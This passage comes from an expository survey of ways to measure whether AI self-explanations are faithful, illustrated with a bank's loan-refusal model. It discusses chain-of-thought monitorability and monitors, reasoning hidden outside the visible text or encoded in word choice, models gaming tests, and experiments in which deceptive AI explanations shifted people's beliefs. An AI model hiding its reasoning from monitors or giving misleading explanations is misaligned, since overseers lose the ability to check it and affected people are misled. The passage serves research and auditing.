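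KL-Nec = D_KL( p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) )

If the bank's model refuses with a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.5 without access to its reasoning, KL-Nec is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. KL-Nec is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference. A second set of measures uses gradients to split the answer's sensitivity into the shares due to the prompt and to the reasoning.

Jia and colleagues checked the measures on science questions with planted hints, keeping only the questions where the hint changed the answer. They used four commercial models to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. It did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sufficiency and gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful, but KL-Nec wrongly rated DeepSeek higher, by a statistically significant margin.

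The paper attributes this to an unexplained bias in KL-Nec. One possible cause is that a model that openly follows a hint doesn't need its written reasoning to do so. If it writes "the professor suggests B, so B" and the tester blocks that reasoning, the model can still find the hint in the prompt. KL-Nec would then be low because the admission was accurate and the decision simple. The success of the other measures is also only modest evidence, since any measure has an even chance of ordering two models correctly by luck.

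When a model is almost certain of its answer, as trained models often are, the KL version of the completeness measure also depends heavily on the exact degree of certainty. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer the gradient measures, which varied more smoothly. However, these require access to the model's weights, which outside auditors seldom have.

Completeness comes closest to what an applicant needs, because a postcode that affects the decision without going through the stated reasoning would violate it. But reasoning, like highlights, can encode an answer, for example by using "insufficient" for one postcode and "inadequate" for another. The reasoning would then count as complete even though it looks like an ordinary comment on income.

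### Removing the concepts that reasoning and answer share

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) change the model's internal activity without editing its text. The tools in the CHIVE experiments, by contrast, only read that activity.

The model answers each question twice, once directly and once after a chain of thought. At the point where it commits to an answer, a sparse autoencoder breaks its activity down into features, which the researchers treat as concepts. They find the concepts that are active both times, subtract them from the direct run, and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

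Δp = (probability of the answer) − (probability after removing the shared concepts)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20, Δp is 0.70. A large value means the direct answer depends on concepts that are also present after the reasoning. Across five open models, removing the same number of other concepts, chosen at random, had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the shared concepts matter.

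Counting shared concepts would be a poor substitute. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reasoning never mentioned some concepts that had a large effect, and some of what it did discuss was missing from the most active concepts.

The test covers only questions where the direct and the reasoned answers agree. Wang and colleagues use this restriction so that an improvement in accuracy doesn't distort the score, but it excludes every case in which the reasoning changed the answer. A model that chose its answer before reasoning could also score well, because the concepts behind its decision might remain active while it wrote a justification. The researchers ruled out one trivial version of this by showing that features for the answer's letter contributed almost nothing. They describe Δp as a measure of reused concepts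 and don't claim that it settles whether the reasoning is faithful.

The size of Δp also varies with the questions and the part of the model tested. Qwen3-8B scored 0.92 on easy science questions and 0.17 on school mathematics problems, averaged over all its layers (the successive stages of its computation). The fall in probability can't exceed the starting probability, so the maximum score is lower on questions that a model struggles to answer directly. On logic questions, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.15 across its layers but reached 0.35 at its highest-scoring layer. Wang and colleagues consider it acceptable to report either figure, so a provider could choose the larger one.

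### Necessary reasoning and honest afterthoughts

None of these scores measures candour. The model described earlier writes harshly about an applicant's income because of her postcode, then bases its decision on what it wrote. If a tester edits the last line of the reasoning from "refuse" to "approve" in 100 such cases and the decision changes in 95, the score is 0.95, even though none of the 100 texts mentions the postcode. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be necessary while omitting information that matters. A provider could raise this score just by telling the model to end its reasoning with a verdict and copy that verdict as its decision.

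By contrast, an honest explanation written after the refusal scores 0, even if it correctly names the postcode as the reason and tells the applicant what she needs to know. A tester can rewrite it 100 times without changing the decision, because the model has already made it.

Refusal letters are normally of this second kind, so a high causal score for the model's private reasoning would not apply to them. An auditor would have to test the letters separately with counterfactual applications.

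### Monitorability

Someone who oversees an AI system may only need to detect one thing about a decision, such as whether it used a postcode. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended, based on its actions, outputs and other evidence as well as its reasoning. The monitorability of the chain of thought alone is how well a reader can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from that text.

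*Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper from OpenAI, scores this with g-mean²:

g-mean² = (share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears)

If a monitor flags 80 of 100 decisions that used the postcode and clears 90 of 100 that didn't, the score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. A model therefore gains nothing by listing every detail of the application if the monitor can't tell which details mattered. Unlike the editing tests, the score doesn't require the text to cause the answer. Even if the postcode's decisive role is never stated in the reasoning, an alert reader could infer it from a remark about an "unstable neighbourhood".

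The result depends on both the model and the monitor. A stronger monitor may find clues that a weaker one misses, and a monitor that detects postcodes won't necessarily detect surnames. OpenAI used its own GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for its main results.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that reading a model's reasoning worked better than watching its actions alone, and that the most advanced models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, although Anthropic's cue experiments had shown that length doesn't guarantee this.

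*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper co-written by OpenAI's chief scientist and endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warned that this monitorability might be fragile and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) later reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text.

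Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of how monitorability changes as developers build a model. It relies on two indirect indicators, which are how capable a model is without written reasoning and how much control it has over what its reasoning contains. Better base models and some design changes raised capability without written reasoning, and some kinds of training could increase a model's control over its reasoning. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

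AISI reached a similar view from its tests of new models before release. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. This evidence is more direct than OpenAI's forecast, and AISI doesn't sell the models.

The trend is compatible with Young's finding that newer models in two families disclosed planted cues more often, because a model can disclose crude hints more often while doing more of its reasoning outside the text. Loan decisions may be especially prone to this hidden reasoning, since a capable model can probably make them without writing anything down. An auditor who read or edited the model's written reasoning could then learn little about why the applicant was refused.

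## Whether the scores agree and can tell true explanations from false ones

An auditor who ran several of these tests on the bank's model could get a high score from one and a low score from another. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example. A classifier judged the sentiment of a line from a film review, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", and four attribution methods each ranked the words by importance. LIME's ranking scored worst on sufficiency, and word omission's scored best. Word omission ranks each word by how far the classifier's confidence falls when that word is deleted. LIME came first and word omission last on a second score, the smallest share of top-ranked words that a tester must delete to reverse the decision.

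Comparisons over many cases also find weak agreement. Wang and colleagues compared their Δp with existing scores for one model on logic questions. The correlation was about 0.10 with tests that edit the text, 0.25 with a test that makes the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, and 0.30 with a score based on the model's internal circuits. They take this as a sign that Δp captures something the other scores miss, but a score that was mostly noise would also correlate weakly with the others.

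Scores agree more when they are variants of one another. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.67 among three measures, but all three measure how much the output varies after the same intervention. Their agreement is evidence that the choice of formula mattered little, but not that the intervention was a good test of faithfulness.

In their paper on omitted cues, Zaman and Srivastava found that other scores rated many of the chains of thought that failed the cue test as faithful, including more than half of them in some models. Both results can be right, because a paragraph about income may leave out the postcode and still be necessary for the refusal.

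Some scores barely test whether an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision. In one part of a score used in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), a model writes five questions based on an explanation and then checks whether the explanation answers them. A letter that falsely blames a decision on an applicant's income could easily answer five questions about her income.

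### Diagnosticity

To find out which score to trust, a tester needs pairs of explanations where one is known to be more faithful than the other. Chan and colleagues define a score's diagnosticity as the probability that it ranks such a pair correctly. If u is more faithful than v, and F is the score:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

A score that assigned numbers at random would have a diagnosticity of 0.5, or 50%, if ties never occurred.

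The pairs are hard to find. Chan and colleagues used highlights from LIME and other attribution methods as the more faithful explanation in each pair, and random importance numbers as the less faithful one. They can't guarantee that every pair is labelled correctly, but they prove that if each label has at least a 95% chance of being right, the estimated diagnosticity is within 5 points of the true value. Nobody knows the actual chance, but Chan and colleagues argue that it must be high because random numbers ignore the model.

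One study tested how often six scores rated an explanation from a real attribution method above random numbers, using 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. For the classifier based on BERT, an older language model, the best score was comprehensiveness, which rated the real method higher in an average of 76.7% of pairs. Sufficiency averaged 73.6%.

The score that checks only whether deleting the top word reverses the decision had the lowest average, 8.1%. Deleting that word usually doesn't reverse the decision, so most pairs tie, and Chan and colleagues count a tie as a failure. If each tie counted as half a point, the average would probably be slightly above 50%.

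Attribution methods can easily outscore random numbers, however, and some of them work much like the scores themselves. Word omission, for example, measures how much the model's confidence falls when a word is deleted, and comprehensiveness measures almost the same thing. A score with high diagnosticity in this test may also fail to detect a sensible but false explanation, such as the letter about income.

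In *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) tested their own score for explanations written in sentences. They created bad explanations by withholding part of the input from the model that writes them, and they report that the score was sensitive to this change. But an explanation written without the relevant facts may be incoherent, and a tester also needs false explanations that read as well as true ones.

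### Editing what the model believes

Zaman and Srivastava got such pairs by editing models, as in the earlier example of two copies that encode different capitals for France. In another pair, one copy represents the singer Rihanna as a lawyer and the other as a researcher. Both copies answer that she is not a singer, and their explanations are equally fluent, but each copy's explanation is false of the other copy.

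In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by adding the new facts to the prompt, and they wrote the explanations artificially so that each one stated the relevant fact. There were four tasks (checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps) and two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Ties counted as half. These are the results over the eight combinations of task and model:

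| Score | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Early Answering (cut the reasoning short) | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

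Filler Tokens replaces the reasoning with rows of dots and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. It was the only score to beat chance by a statistically significant margin in all eight combinations. On multi-step reasoning, the hardest task, it scored 0.68 for Qwen and 0.59 for Gemma, so it ranked roughly a third or more of the pairs wrongly.

Measuring confidence was essential. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, the Filler Tokens result on Qwen's fact-checking fell from 0.83 to exactly 0.50.

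CC-SHAP's lowest and highest results both come from the analogy task, where the edits were unreliable. An edited model should assign a higher probability to its true explanation than to the false one, but this happened in fewer than half of the analogy cases. Zaman and Srivastava advise against relying on those results.

Simulatability scores 0.50 because of the test's design. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so a predictor forecasts that answer equally well with either. Asking the edited model a new question, such as whether Rihanna is a lawyer, would distinguish the two explanations. The result therefore isn't evidence against forecasting tests that use counterfactuals.

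A more serious problem is that Filler Tokens scored only 0.49 to 0.53 on the four tasks when Qwen wrote its own explanations. Paraphrasing had the best overall record, at 0.51 to 0.67. Zaman and Srivastava found no statistically significant overall difference between artificial and model-written explanations. They add that on analogies and counting, the model's explanations often failed to reflect the edit, which makes the labels for those tasks doubtful. But that doesn't account for Filler Tokens' fall from 0.83 to 0.49 on fact-checking. Auditors deal with model-written explanations, and the best score in the table has not been shown to work on them.

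The method also can't test every score. It applies a score to a finished explanation, so it doesn't suit tests in which the model has to write a new explanation after each change to the input. It also doesn't suit scores that can only be calculated for a whole dataset, such as the phi-CCT, which measures the correlation between mentions of inserted words and those words' effect on decisions. The mention scores therefore still lack a comparable check.

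### Three classifiers, one set of answers

Two testers can also disagree while running the same test. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, returned to the 10,276 cases in which a planted cue had changed a model's answer, and classified the same reasoning texts in three ways:

- A word search looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". Any match counted as an acknowledgement, which gave an overall rate of 74.4%.
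- A combined method used the same search, then had three language models vote on the texts without a match. This gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the text treated the cue as a reason for the answer, and a passing mention was not enough. This gave 69.7%, the figure in Young's main study.

The gap was largest for the professor's opinion, where the combined method's rate was 97.3% and Sonnet's was 53.9%. In 883 cases only the combined method found an acknowledgement, and in two only Sonnet did. For the cue about an automatic grader, the two rates were within 3 points. Young's cue-by-cue figures for the word search add up to about 82%, not 74.4%, so one or the other must be wrong, but the range from 69.7% to 82.6% doesn't depend on either.

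A typical disputed text mentions that the professor suggested B, then describes a careful analysis that also arrives at B. The word search passes the text because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet fails it because the text presents the analysis as the reason. Young considers both readings defensible and has no human labels to decide between them.

Sonnet's reading is better for judging an explanation, because the model had given a different answer without the cue, which makes a claim to have reached B independently misleading. Sonnet can still be too lenient. It accepted a vague remark about the "expected format" as an acknowledgement of an answer hidden in the question's tags.

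The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models:

| Model | Word search | Combined method | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 55.1% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9% | 80.2% | 56.9% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the combined method but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings of all 12 models was 0.67, with an uncertainty range from 0.16 to 0.90. Some comparisons held when the classifier changed. The newer DeepSeek model scored higher than R1 under all three classifiers, and Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than the older QwQ-32B, so Young's finding that newer models in these families disclosed more cues is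 fairly reliable.

### Do larger models explain themselves better?

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks they studied, but Siegel and colleagues found in 2025 that such models were more faithful on every measure they used.

Much of this conflict arises because the two teams measured different things. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the reasoning, while Siegel and colleagues tested whether explanations mentioned influential words. Suppose a small model can't compare an applicant's debts with her income unless it writes out the calculation, but a large model can. Altering the written calculation would change the small model's decision but not the large model's, so the small model would score higher on a test like Lanham's. The large model could still score higher on a test like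 Siegel's if it were better at naming debt as the reason.

Results also vary within a single score, so the difference between the tests doesn't explain everything. In Somov and colleagues' experiments, the largest Qwen model followed edits to its intermediate results far more often than the smallest on chemistry marking, but far less often on factual claims. In Young's data, OLMo-3.1-32B scored 24 points higher than the smaller OLMo-3-7B under Sonnet but 8 points lower under the combined method.

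A score's ability to tell true explanations from false ones can also change with the size of the model. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their fact-checking test with three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The diagnosticity of Adding Mistakes was 0.53 at 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.68 at 32 billion and 0.32 at 72 billion. For the largest model, it gave the false explanation the better score about two-thirds of the time. If a larger model gets a lower score on such a test, its explanations may still be no less faithful than a smaller model's.

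*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) compares the internal activity that causes a model's answer with the activity that causes its explanation. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with alignment tuning, which is extra training to make a model behave as people want, tended to give more faithful explanations. Comparing a small model without this training to a large one with it would therefore mix the effects of size and training.

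In forecasting tests, larger models did not consistently explain themselves better. NSG, the share of a predictor's avoidable errors that explanations remove, was much lower for the smallest Qwen 3 model than for the 32-billion-parameter version, but a small Gemma model scored higher than every commercial system. Very small models seem to explain themselves badly, but beyond that, model size is a poor guide to whether a bank's refusal letters are accurate.

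### When the same input gets different answers

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. They based their argument on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had identified behind such tests: that the same reasoning gives the same predictions, that similar inputs get similar decisions if the reasoning is similar, and that each part of an input contributes separately.

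Tests that check an explanation by altering the input are less reliable for language models, because the models' answers vary between runs, change after tiny edits and draw on knowledge from training. A model may assign a sentiment to a review after a tester has removed every word that expresses one. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Altered inputs can make a model refuse to answer, or can contain hidden patterns that it could use to game the test.

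Varying answers are a serious problem for any test that runs each input once. Suppose the bank's model approves an applicant in 70% of runs, whatever her postcode. A tester who runs her application once with each of two postcodes will see different decisions 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and may wrongly conclude that the postcode mattered. With 50 runs for each postcode, the two approval rates would differ by more than about 18 percentage points only one time in 20. Matton and Karvonen, with their colleagues, both addressed the problem by collecting dozens of answers to each version of an input, though this takes much more computation.

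Variation in a model's answers also cannot account for most of the shortfall in forecasting scores. Mayne and colleagues estimate that Qwen3-32B could have reached more than twice its actual NSG even with this variation.

Forecasting tests also avoid some of the other objections, because they don't need deleted words or artificial inputs. Explanations improved the forecasts for every model that Mayne and colleagues tested, which would be hard to explain if self-explanations had no connection with how models decide. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite the study, but a footnote sets simulatability aside as "rooted in" faithfulness and plausibility, so they don't answer this evidence.

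However, the forecasts don't refute their doubts about faithfulness. They also argue that models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, and most of the gain in NSG remained when a different company's model wrote the explanation. Their objections are strongest against tests that delete words or rely on one run, and weaker against repeated tests on realistic inputs. They accept that people can't safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so people still need some way to test faithfulness.

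### What a published score should state

A figure such as "82% faithful" can't be compared with another without four further pieces of information.

A provider should state the score's **construct**, which is the property it measures. The score may measure whether an explanation mentions an influential factor, whether it relies on that factor as a reason, whether it improves forecasts, or whether the answer depends on the reasoning. If a diagnosticity result exists for the score, the provider should give it for a similar task, model size and type of explanation.

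**The test inputs** matter, including how the tester chose or altered them, how many runs each one had and what prompt the model received. In deletion tests, the amount of deleted text also matters. Sun adjusts the number of highlighted words so that methods that mark long phrases don't delete more than methods that mark single words. When the test cases come from the explanation, as in Kim and colleagues' tests, some explanations get easier tests than others.

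A score can depend on the choice of classifier, or of predictor in a forecasting test. Sia and colleagues point out that one explanation of one model could get two different scores if the tester changed the external model that checks it. Young recommends publishing the full prompt of any judge model.

Reports should give **the range** of results from different reasonable methods. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same data and reporting both results, for example "69.7% to 82.6%". Sonnet's judgements on all 10,276 cases cost only $48.99. Reports should also give the ordinary statistical uncertainty, which the range doesn't measure. With so many cases, this was less than one percentage point either way for each of Young's overall rates, much smaller than the gap between classifiers.

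The bank could report, for instance, that it changed only the postcode on 2,000 applications and ran each version 50 times with the prompt it uses for real applicants. It could add that, among the applications where the approval rate moved by at least 30 percentage points, 41% of refusal letters gave the postcode as a reason according to a judge model, and 58% mentioned it according to a word search. Another bank could repeat the test on its own model and compare the results.

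## How explanations persuade people, and why user ratings reward it

The bank could ask people to rate its letters instead of running each application 50 times. A survey needs no access to the model, works for highlights as well as sentences, and produces a figure that looks easy to understand, such as 4.2 out of 5. It also suits research that aims to gain users' trust, a common aim in work on explanations, because a higher trust rating looks like success. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how DARPA, the US military's research agency, turned the subject into a formal field with a 2016 programme whose main objective was users' trust.

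Some survey questions measure whether an explanation persuaded the user. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation for a system that identifies fake reviews. One of its trust statements was "The explanation made me believe the AI made the right decision." Another statement was "The explanation made the AI's decision-making process more transparent." A false letter about income could lead an applicant to agree with this one too, by making her feel that she understood the process, even though the statement sounds closer to a measure of faithfulness.

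User ratings are also easy to raise. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts about a model's decisions, with and without an AI-written explanation. The explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. But people tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, so a rise in perceived understanding is weak evidence that people understand more.

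Such ratings measure only plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) unintentionally illustrates this. The first round of the study used no real model. The researchers chose the "AI" suggestions in advance, then highlighted the data that fitted each one. The highlights could not have been faithful, because there was no decision process for them to describe, but participants could not have known this from what they saw on their screens.

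### Trust, reliance and well-placed reliance

Studies of explanations often merge three outcomes. Trust is an attitude, which *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) describes as a willingness to rely on a system. Reliance is behaviour, which testers measure by how often people follow the system's advice. Well-placed reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

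Suppose a loan officer reviews 100 of the bank model's recommendations, of which 70 are right. These invented figures show what might happen with no explanations, with persuasive ones, and with evidence that she can check:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Checkable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 56 of 70 | 63 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
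| Reliance | 68% | 84% | 69% |
| Correct final decisions | 74% | 72% | 87% |
| False trust | 18% | 25% | 9% |

Persuasive explanations raise the officer's reliance on the AI by 16 points but make her decisions slightly worse. Showing her the evidence barely changes her overall reliance, but she makes far fewer mistakes.

The last row shows false trust, a measure from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). It is the share of wrong answers among those a person accepts as correct, so in the first column it is 12/68. False trust depends heavily on how often the system errs. If the model were right 95% of the time, an officer who approved everything without reading it would have a false trust of only 5%. The first two rows don't have this problem because they count right and wrong recommendations separately.

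### The same rating for right and wrong answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured ratings and reliance in the same experiment. It was preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them the answer of a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with clickable sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale:

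| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rating when right | Rating when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Explanations roughly doubled the ratings, but right and wrong answers got almost identical ratings. The high acceptance of wrong answers in the first row is partly because the questions were hard. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

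Explanations still raised participants' overall accuracy from 44.5% to 47.7%, because they increased acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. Sources alone raised it further, to 52.6%. Adding explanations to the sources produced the highest user ratings, but it also increased the share of wrong answers that participants accepted from 68.2% to 76.9%. A provider that chose its format by user ratings would therefore show both, and its users would catch fewer errors than with sources alone.

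### A plain explanation persuades better than a sales pitch

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, by Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (May 2026), reports a preregistered experiment with 320 people on the effect of persuasive wording. Each participant made 20 judgements about either whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a pupil passed a course. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the predictions. One group of 80 saw only the predictions. The other three groups of 80 also saw explanations, which were neutral for one group, somewhat persuasive for another and extremely persuasive for the third.

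The researchers expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance, lower accuracy and make people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Neither accuracy nor the link between confidence and accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with predictions alone, but it seemed to fall back when the explanations were extremely persuasive. Participants may have found the exaggerated language off-putting.

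In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the extra reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong. With predictions alone, 24 of 80 people were more accurate than the AI, compared with 25 with neutral explanations and 18 and 19 with the two persuasive versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study's clearest effect came from calm, ordinary explanations, so an auditor who checked the bank's letters only for manipulative language would miss it.

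The participants also learned after each judgement whether they were right. Applicants who receive one refusal letter get no such feedback, so they have less chance to discover that a convincing explanation can accompany a wrong decision.

### When people change their answers

An observer can't tell whether someone who agrees with an AI was persuaded by it or already thought the same. Spillner and colleagues separated the two by asking participants for a decision before and after they saw the AI's suggestion. The 283 people in the analysis each predicted whether 15 university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out.

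When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they had a limited ability to tell good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion, since the AI was right on 73% of the tasks.

Text explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. These people switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of the cases where it was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong. For people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. Spillner and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory and did not test it for statistical significance.

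The text also seemed more persuasive than highlights, although both were designed to convey the same kind of information. The odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with text as with no explanation, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.0 to 21.7, while highlights had no significant effect. The comparison is also imperfect because the text came from the second round, which used a real model, and the highlights came from the first.

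Many participants hardly read the explanations. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of those who saw it didn't comply. All of them had already chosen the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. A high rating may therefore come from someone who only glanced at the explanation and liked the decision.

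### Explanations for false claims

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested what happens when an AI argues for something false. In their preregistered experiment, 589 people in the US rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. The researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is FALSE because...", including for true headlines.

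A wrong verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation shifted these ratings by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the total change came from the verdict, but the explanation made both effects more than 40% larger.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A simpler possible cause is the rating scale. If a reader already gives a true headline a 4, an honest explanation can raise the rating by only one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by three. The comparison was not preregistered, and it doesn't establish that lies are inherently more convincing.

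Scoring well on a standard test of careful thinking did not reliably protect people from deceptive explanations, and neither did having low trust in AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also reports that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation. That version included trivia questions as well, and one of its examples appears to be mislabelled. Aircraft flight recorders, or black boxes, are orange, but the example treats the claim that they are black as true and the explanation that they are bright orange as deceptive.

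*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that people reported almost the same trust in deliberately manipulated explanations of wrong answers as in ordinary explanations of right answers.

All these experiments tested whether people accept wrong answers, not whether they notice that an explanation misreports how the AI reached its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues state explicitly that their explanations give reasons why an answer is correct, which need not be the model's reasons for choosing it. Noticing a false account of a decision is probably harder, because an applicant can't look up what the bank's model did with her postcode the way a reader can look up a news story.

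### What helps people spot errors

Contradictions in an explanation help people reject wrong answers. In three of Theta's 12 explained wrong answers, the explanation contradicted the answer. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed in other ways. Danry and colleagues similarly found that deceptive explanations were less convincing when the stated reason didn't support the verdict. But a provider can edit out contradictions without correcting the decision or making the explanation more faithful.

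Even these obvious faults lowered ratings only slightly. The average rating for the quality of the justification was 5.13 out of 7 for Theta's inconsistent explanations and 5.59 for the consistent ones.

Participants could compare Theta's answers with the sources, and 45 people wrote that they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with a source. However, 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. Some said that links alone made an answer more credible, so links could also make people trust an answer that the linked pages don't support. The sources in the experiment were real and generally accurate, but a provider's sources might not be.

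People check more when checking is easy. Warren and colleagues (whose study is also chapter 7 of Sun's doctoral thesis) put the evidence in the same window as the AI's verdict. They asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score.

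Almost two thirds of participants (64%) opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. This difference was much larger than in Spillner's study, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The type of explanation did not significantly affect these rates.

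People who saw full explanations found them more helpful and checked the evidence less, but made no better use of the AI's advice. The two groups with full explanations rated them 3.80 and 3.88 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 3.32 for the bare restatement that the third group saw. Only 55% and 57% of those two groups opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of the third group.

Participants who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, though these correlations were weak. Warren and colleagues report a stronger positive correlation between trust and following the AI's advice (0.43), but this is hard to reconcile with the negative correlation they report within each of the three groups. Every group had access to the evidence, so their experiment also can't show how much it helped. The experiment with Theta is a better test because it compared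 answers with and without sources.

Giving both sides may also reduce false trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* found the highest false trust when explanations only supported the AI's answer, and the lowest when they described both its merits and its faults. Each version had only 25 participants. The AI was also wrong half the time, so the benefit may be smaller for a more accurate system. The result is plausible, though, because listing an answer's faults gives the reader a reason to doubt it.

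Spillner and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less. One of these designs asked people to decide for themselves first, as Spillner's study did. But the longer Spillner's participants spent on their first decision, the less likely they were to change it, which could also lead them to reject good advice.

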